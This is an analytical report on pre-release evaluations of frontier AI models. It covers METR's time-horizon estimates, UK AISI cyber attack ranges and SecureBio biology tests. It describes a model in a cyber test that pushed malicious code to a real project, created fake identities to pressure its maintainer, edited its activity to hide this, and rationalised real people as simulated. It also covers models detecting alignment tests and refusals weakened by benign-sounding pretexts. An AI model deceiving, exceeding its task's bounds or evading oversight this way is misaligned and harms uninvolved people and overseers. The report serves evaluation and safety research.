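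The horizon is also a poor guide to the share of jobs a model could do. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

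### The result for Mythos Preview

METR added Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement. It reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" applies only to the central estimate, so a true horizon of ten hours would also be consistent with the data. The result applies only to the early version, which may have been better or worse at the tasks than the version Anthropic's partners used.

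Two and a half months earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but the comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than this overlap suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and both models attempted the same suite. For example, if METR's long tasks happen to be unusually easy, both horizons are too high. According to The Decoder, METR thought that its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best ones then known, but that results in this range could not support precise comparisons or extrapolations.

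### Why the upper bound is so loose

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, an evaluator needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the Mythos Preview test, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

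Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's horizon precisely. In a made-up example, each task takes a person 20 hours, the slope is 0.4, and the model tries each task once and completes three. The chance of exactly three successes is 23% if the model's true horizon is 10 hours, 29% if it is 16 hours, and 34% if it is 50 hours. These chances are so close that the result would barely help distinguish the three horizons. Repeating the same five tasks would help less than adding new ones, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task.

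No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 55 hours depends heavily on the assumption that success keeps falling along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. The lower bound is more reliable because the suite has many more tasks of a few hours or less.

The human times for the long tasks are also weak. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other 26. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could easily take a person 6 hours or 40. The times for the longest tasks are also more likely to be too high than too low, since some of these tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them.

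METR's March note tried other reasonable ways of analysing the results for Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

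A model can get a lower score by doing better on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when Opus 4.6 failed a few of them, the best fit was a flatter curve. With no very long tasks to constrain the other end, that curve fell to 50% at a longer task length, which raised the model's horizon.

The result for private tasks depends mostly on the five tasks of RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 did much better on these than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, going from no successes to a perfect score on one of them. Public tasks might have ended up in the training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. METR attributes the result to the model being good at this type of task and to the large effect that a handful of tasks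 can have.

The correction for noise is very uncertain, and METR asked readers not to put much weight on it. Other corrections would raise the horizon. METR averages only the successful human attempts and ignores anyone who gave up, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

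Nobody has published the same checks for Mythos Preview. Its time horizon was closer than Opus 4.6's to the limit of what the suite can measure, so the estimate is probably at least as sensitive to these choices. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours with this suite as unreliable.

### What long tasks demand

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. All of the runs could in theory be finished in about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and people have to review suspicious runs. Several of the access windows described earlier were no longer than one to two weeks. METR can keep reading transcripts after its access ends, but it can't run the model again if it then finds that a task was broken or the token budget was too small.

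The developer also has to provide a lot of computing. Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens on one attempt at a 16-hour task. Six attempts at each of 30 such tasks would use 1.8 billion. If the developer's rate limits are too low, the evaluator has to spread the runs over more days or cut the token budget. Unreleased models also tend to have unfamiliar interfaces. Before the test can start, METR has to debug its connection to the model and restrict who can use the model.

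METR also needs confidentiality. It has published only about 15% of its tasks. If a developer stored the others and later trained a model on them, METR would overestimate that model's time horizon and have to replace tasks that took months to prepare. When METR tests an open model, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no data. With a closed model, it has to send its private tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep the data.

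Measuring how long people take is probably the hardest part to scale up. Ten new tasks of 40 hours each, with four successful attempts per task, would take 1,600 hours of skilled work, or about 40 weeks for one full-time engineer. Failed attempts would add hours without producing usable times. Finding people who can do the tasks also gets harder. METR staff have said that the existing human times, which are incomplete, took several researcher-years to collect.

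METR agrees with the complaint that it has too few long tasks and has been trying to build more. One attempt was MirrorCode, a set of tasks it developed with the research organisation Epoch AI, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, a job Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. Models could do part of the set before it was finished, and the tasks were less representative of METR's other work than METR had hoped.

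### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that public models are getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

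Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon came from the old tasks, so it can't be compared directly with a horizon measured on the new ones. An earlier change of tasks shows how much the choice can affect results. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Comparing Mythos Preview with the models of November would require running it on the new tasks.

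The measured speed of progress also depends on the tasks used. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, it found a doubling time of 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling times were 109 and 89 days. These differences make forecasting difficult. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra predicted 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she decided that this was much too conservative.

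Doubling times are less sensitive than horizons to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, but their growth rate is unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, whereas a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and progress on them look too slow.

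A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they argue that evaluators should recheck the relation between time and difficulty whenever they add longer tasks, because nobody knows in advance whether a 100-hour task is harder for a model than a 50-hour one in the way the curve implies.

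METR also tested work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful to its researchers.

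One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. This is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Evaluators have the same difficulty, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

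### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common criticism of time horizons is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR largely accepts this. In its original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For example, a program may pass every test but be too confusing for anyone else to maintain.

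Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, Naam finds that horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-based horizons by converting scores from a different, combined capability scale, not from METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is this large. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

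METR's main reply is that it never meant its horizons to predict this. Its tasks give the model everything it needs, whereas an employee's request may depend on months of earlier conversations. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it, and the judgment tasks in the November update are part of that work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the change but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

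The best evidence of how an unreleased model performs on real work is often in the records of its developer, whose employees are the only people using it. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish some of this data. Naam complains that Anthropic, which built Mythos Preview, has not released data of the same detail and quality.

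## Cyber attack simulations: the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute ran these tests before Anthropic released the model to its partners. In May it published better results for a newer checkpoint. In July one of its tests of a successor, Claude Mythos 5, went badly wrong when the model, which had a live internet connection, tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

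### Two kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the tester hides a piece of data, the "flag", in a vulnerable system, and the model must find and exploit a weakness to get it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* counts 95 of these narrow tasks in the institute's suite, in four tiers of difficulty. A task might require attacking a website or reverse engineering a program, which means working out how it functions without its source code. CTFs are easy to mark, but each one tests a single skill in isolation.

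A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps together, using what it finds on one machine to get into the next. According to The Decoder, the institute's first range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and the model starts without any passwords. It must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

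Errors matter much more in a long chain of steps than in a set of separate challenges. A model that gets any given step right 95% of the time, which would be an excellent score on CTFs, would finish the 32-step range only 0.95³², or 19%, of the time if it had one try at each step. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly raise the completion rate, so a large improvement on the range doesn't necessarily mean an equally large improvement in skill.

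### The April results

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for the model on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the attack simulation The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished the simulation.

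A finished attempt counts as 32 steps, so Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. Most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview finished.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

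### Why more tokens kept helping

UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers of capture-the-flag challenges, 50 million on the two harder tiers and 100 million on the cyber ranges. It found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected it to get further with more.

One likely reason is that a failed step does not end the attempt. The agent can read the error message, look for another way in, and keep what it has already gained. In the example above, a second independent try at each step would raise the success rate per step from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of finishing from 19% to 92%. Real second tries help less, because a model that gets something wrong about a system will often get it wrong again. The scaffold also keeps such a long attempt going by periodically replacing the earlier part of the record with a summary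 (context compaction).

A range score therefore describes a model together with its budget. To compare models over time, the institute deliberately sets a low budget. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the narrow tasks, capped at 2.5 million tokens each, to estimate cyber time horizons at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, but how far above is unknown, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, despite the cap. METR had the same problem with its long software tasks.

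### What the ranges left out

The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The scenario also assumed that the attacker was already inside the network.

In a real company, someone might notice the second failed login and disconnect the machine. That would hurt a model that relies on retries more than one that succeeds on the first try, so a large token budget probably helps more on these ranges than it would in a real attack.

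UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to them. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It is building harder ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

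### The May retest and the limits of ten attempts

After the April report, the institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, becoming the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Anthropic's partners were using this same version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. For several weeks, the institute's published results had therefore described an earlier and apparently weaker model than the one the partners had. The institute could correct this only because Anthropic gave it access again after the restricted release.

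Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model's true success rate is p, the share of successes in ten attempts will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/10), the standard error. A 95% interval (by Wilson's method) contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. Take the first checkpoint's 3 of 10:

- If p were 60%, the standard error would be 15.5 percentage points. Multiplied by 1.96, this is about 30 points, so an observed 30% is only just compatible with it.
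- If p were 11%, the standard error would be about 10 points, and 1.96 of them would reach up to about 30% from below.

The interval for 3 of 10 is therefore about 11% to 60%. The same method gives about 31% to 83% for 6 of 10.

| Model and date of report | The Last Ones | 95% interval | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Not completed |
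| GPT-5.5, 30 April | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Not completed |

The two Mythos Preview intervals overlap a great deal, and comparing the checkpoints directly doesn't settle which is better either. The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. If both were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to pass the usual 5% threshold. Telling true rates of 30% and 60% apart four times out of five would take about 42 attempts with each checkpoint, which could use up to 8.4 billion tokens in total. I still think the newer checkpoint is better, because it also improved on Cooling Tower and other benchmarks point the same way.

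The first comparison with GPT-5.5 was even less informative. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, which is the most even split possible for five successes. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported these scores as a sign that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. On expert CTFs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The institute's earlier report had given Mythos Preview 73%, so which model ranks higher depends on the report used.

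Ten attempts can reveal very large differences, such as 0 of 10 against 5 of 10, which would be unlikely to come from luck alone. They can also show that an attack is possible, which is often what a government most needs to know, since a patient attacker needs only one success if nobody notices the failures. The ranges did not test whether anyone would notice them.

### What people without access could work out

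Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking skill. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In June the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks on one scale, reading some of the scores off published charts.

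On that scale, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The review found that some people had thought the models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to it. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer benchmarks that require working exploits against real software showed a much larger gap.

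The case is weaker for finding vulnerabilities, which is a different skill from exploiting them. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so partners may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

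Someone with access could have settled part of this by giving each model the same budget. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, and The Decoder reported that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The institute's recent range tests give each model the same number of tokens, which favours a model with expensive tokens, whereas a criminal with a fixed amount of money might prefer a cheaper one.

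Outsiders also depend on how fully evaluators publish their results. Epoch AI could not include the first completions of Cooling Tower in its scale because the institute's May post reported how often the model finished but not how many steps it completed on average.

### The July incident

The institute's later test of Mythos 5 was part of a routine comparison of an existing range with a new one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models. Following the institute's standard practice, staff left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the model.

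In 10 of the 122 attempts, agents acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 attempts to Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in total.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

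The institute had given the model an internet connection, so the model did not break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. No one had told it to deceive people. It was trying to solve the exercise, and in some attempts a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain its behaviour, because it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not been clear to staff that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

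The incident also exposed a measurement problem. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The interval calculation above assumes that attempts are independent, but with open internet access, a later attempt can build on an earlier one. A tester who doesn't notice this will overestimate how reliable the results are.

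### Whether the model treated its target as real

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers, all at the institute, took the summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, and let the model continue in a fully simulated environment.

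With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When a further section explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. Yet about four additions were enough for it to usually say, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A questionnaire about right and wrong would therefore have made the model look much better than its behaviour on a long task did.

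Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character, although many real programmers use them. It gave such reasons more often than the other models in the comparison, and they always supported continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They could not test this properly because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

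Several models had this problem. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its attempts that the results it was getting were fabricated.

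Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The institute's researchers say only that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment, which seems right to me.

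The investigation needed unusually good access. The researchers had the full chain of thought for every model and ran them all without cyber filters. Under an agreement with Anthropic, a few people at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Such access is still voluntary. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The institute had access to the model in time to include it in the October investigation.

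### Containment, logging and reporting

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states the basic rule for containment, that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The three replays in which Mythos 5 ignored an instruction not to attack support this rule. Evaluators should still tell a model what is out of bounds and check that the task has a legitimate solution, but neither step contains the model.

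The obvious safeguard is to block internet access by default and open only the connections a task requires. The institute had allowed open access so agents could download tools, but in many tests it could presumably put copies of those tools inside the range instead. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

Evaluators also need to check that the sandbox is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment had a configuration error. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before the test began would probably have revealed the error. OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking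 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the same summer.

Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, so a model tested without it may score lower than it would in a real attack. A simulated internet is safer, but GPT-6 Astra's reaction suggests that strong models may recognize it as a simulation. I would accept some loss of realism, since the alternative is to experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

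Logging matters during a test as well as afterwards. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving the system. The institute is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

Such a monitor should judge the agent's actions rather than rely on its explanation of them. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. Evaluators also need complete records of old tests to search when they learn of a new kind of failure. After the July incident, the institute scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber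 test*. Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in July and counted four by September, when it described a search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

The institute published its incident report on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before that, it told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Cleaning up and notifying users before publishing is a good order to follow, because the people affected may still have malicious files or messages to deal with.

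A private evaluator might find it harder to act so quickly. Under contract terms like OpenAI's, it might need the developer's permission even to describe an attack by the developer's model. Access agreements should let evaluators warn affected people immediately, and should set a deadline after which they can publish an incident report without approval.

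## Biology: SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month. The newer checkpoint beat almost every human expert on four sets of written biology questions. But it refused so many of the practical tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about how well it can do them.

Evaluators can run a whole hacking attack on a practice network, but they can't test a whole biological attack, because that depends on laboratory work and they can't responsibly let people make a dangerous virus to check a model's advice. They have to test what the model knows, what it can design on a computer and how readily it helps, and then infer what the results would mean for a person in a laboratory.

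### Scores against experts

SecureBio gave the newer checkpoint four written tests:

| Test | Subject | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing virology experiments that go wrong | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
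| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The checkpoint outscored every expert on every test, except for one person who answered only two World Class Biology questions. Experts often answered only part of a test, so some of their scores are imprecise.

The typical expert scores only about 22% on the virology test, partly because a respondent has to select all the correct answers to a question. If each question has five options, someone who judges each option correctly 75% of the time gets 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the questions fully right. Someone who judges 88% of the options correctly gets 53%. GPT-5.5's lead over the experts in judging individual options may therefore be smaller than its lead in test scores.

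OpenAI used tougher baselines in some of its own tests, and GPT-5.5 looked less impressive there. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory methods, it scored below the 54% consensus score of 19 scientists with PhDs. A consensus presumably pools the experts' answers, which makes it harder to beat than one typical expert. GPT-5.5 also did poorly at design. Asked to pick the one protein in a group of five that would bind to its target, it succeeded on 0.4% of the problems, even with four tries at each. OpenAI had set 50% as the level for concern.

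### How refusals hide ability

OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio but left the model's refusal training in place. SecureBio therefore had to decide how to score a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and gets 42 of the other 70 right. It scores 42% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI sometimes counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model, which would give this one 72%.

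Excluding refusals can inflate the score of a model that answers only the milder questions. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions.

Refusals affected the results most in the tests where the model worked as an agent. ABC-Bench covers DNA design, programming a laboratory robot, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on it, as other leading models had, but fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at the screening task. In ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio had few attempts left to score.

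GPT-5.5 sometimes helped after refusing. In one ABLE task, it refused at some point in every attempt but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original aims. Counting refusals alone would have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. The models usually gave general ideas without practical detail, but the scientists could sometimes weaken a refusal by giving a harmless-sounding purpose for the request. When one expert described a set of samples and a research aim, the newer checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. The same checkpoint also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the expert pointed it out.

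SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without filters or refusal training. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI a checkpoint with reduced refusals. CAISI tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

A score full of refusals would also be misleading for some legitimate users. OpenAI built a biology model called GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5 and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Its main safeguard is restricting access to approved users. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that biology evaluations have covered such restricted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public releases.

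### Later tests with the safeguards removed

OpenAI gave SecureBio a railfree version of its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before a limited release in June. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the railfree version set a record on a DNA screening task, while the version meant for launch refused the task. The record is less alarming than it sounds because the method the model found was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

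GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 according to SecureBio. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, compared with 53% for the April checkpoint. The higher figure may come from the released model, since OpenAI had said that the tested checkpoints differed slightly from it and that SecureBio planned to repeat the tests. Different test settings could also explain the gap.

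SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. Its access began on 26 October, and it delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That gave it three working weeks, more than the six weekdays it had with GPT-5.5 but less than the EU Code's example of 20 business days. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the virology test, three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than before on two of the other written tests.

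Tests of the extra versions revealed a fault in the safeguards. With all its safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in a DNA screening test. With only the filters off, it refused 2.1%, so anyone who got past the filters would have met few refusals. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the same condition. SecureBio reported the fault on 30 October, and on 6 November OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio confirmed the repair with the same test that had exposed the fault, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of hazardous request.

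Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's separate BioTIER test uses 542 prompts to measure whether a model refuses hazardous questions and answers harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts after its limited release, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeating the test regularly. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%.

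### What SecureBio and OpenAI concluded

GPT-5.5 tended to give general ideas, which SecureBio thought probably limited its value to novices. Experts could still use it to find the bottlenecks in a project, choose a research direction or work with biological design tools. SecureBio had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model. It concluded that the potential for helping experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

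OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology, a level at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards. It had done the same for GPT-5.4, so SecureBio's results probably did not change the decision.

OpenAI's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, repeats most of SecureBio's findings, including the warning about experts. But it says the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than OpenAI's previous leading model, whereas SecureBio's report describes their behaviour as consistent with GPT-5.4. On BioTIER, the newer checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, although the comparison is unfair because GPT-5.4 had its filters on. Readers can see the difference in wording only because SecureBio published its own report.

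### What evaluators can publish

Publishing a question about why a dangerous experiment failed, together with the right answer, would give readers advice on how to do the experiment. SecureBio withholds material if it covers a topic that BioTIER marks for refusal, or if academics, officials or other outside experts advise against publishing it. In the GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio quoted one of the model's refusals but replaced the aim of the task with "dual-use objective" (dual-use research can serve both good and harmful ends).

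Developers see a draft and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove bad results. SecureBio also promises to state whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Keeping test questions secret protects the public and also helps keep the tests reliable. SecureBio shares some questions with no one and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared questions, to check whether the latter have leaked into training data. For its private tests, it does not give developers the answers, and it reports only overall scores so that developers cannot train a model to do well on particular questions.

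Outsiders can't tell whether a hidden question is hard, whether its official answer is right, or whether a model could guess that answer from the wording. SecureBio has addressed the last problem with a second version of the virology test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts had not inflated its score much.

### Whether a person could do the work

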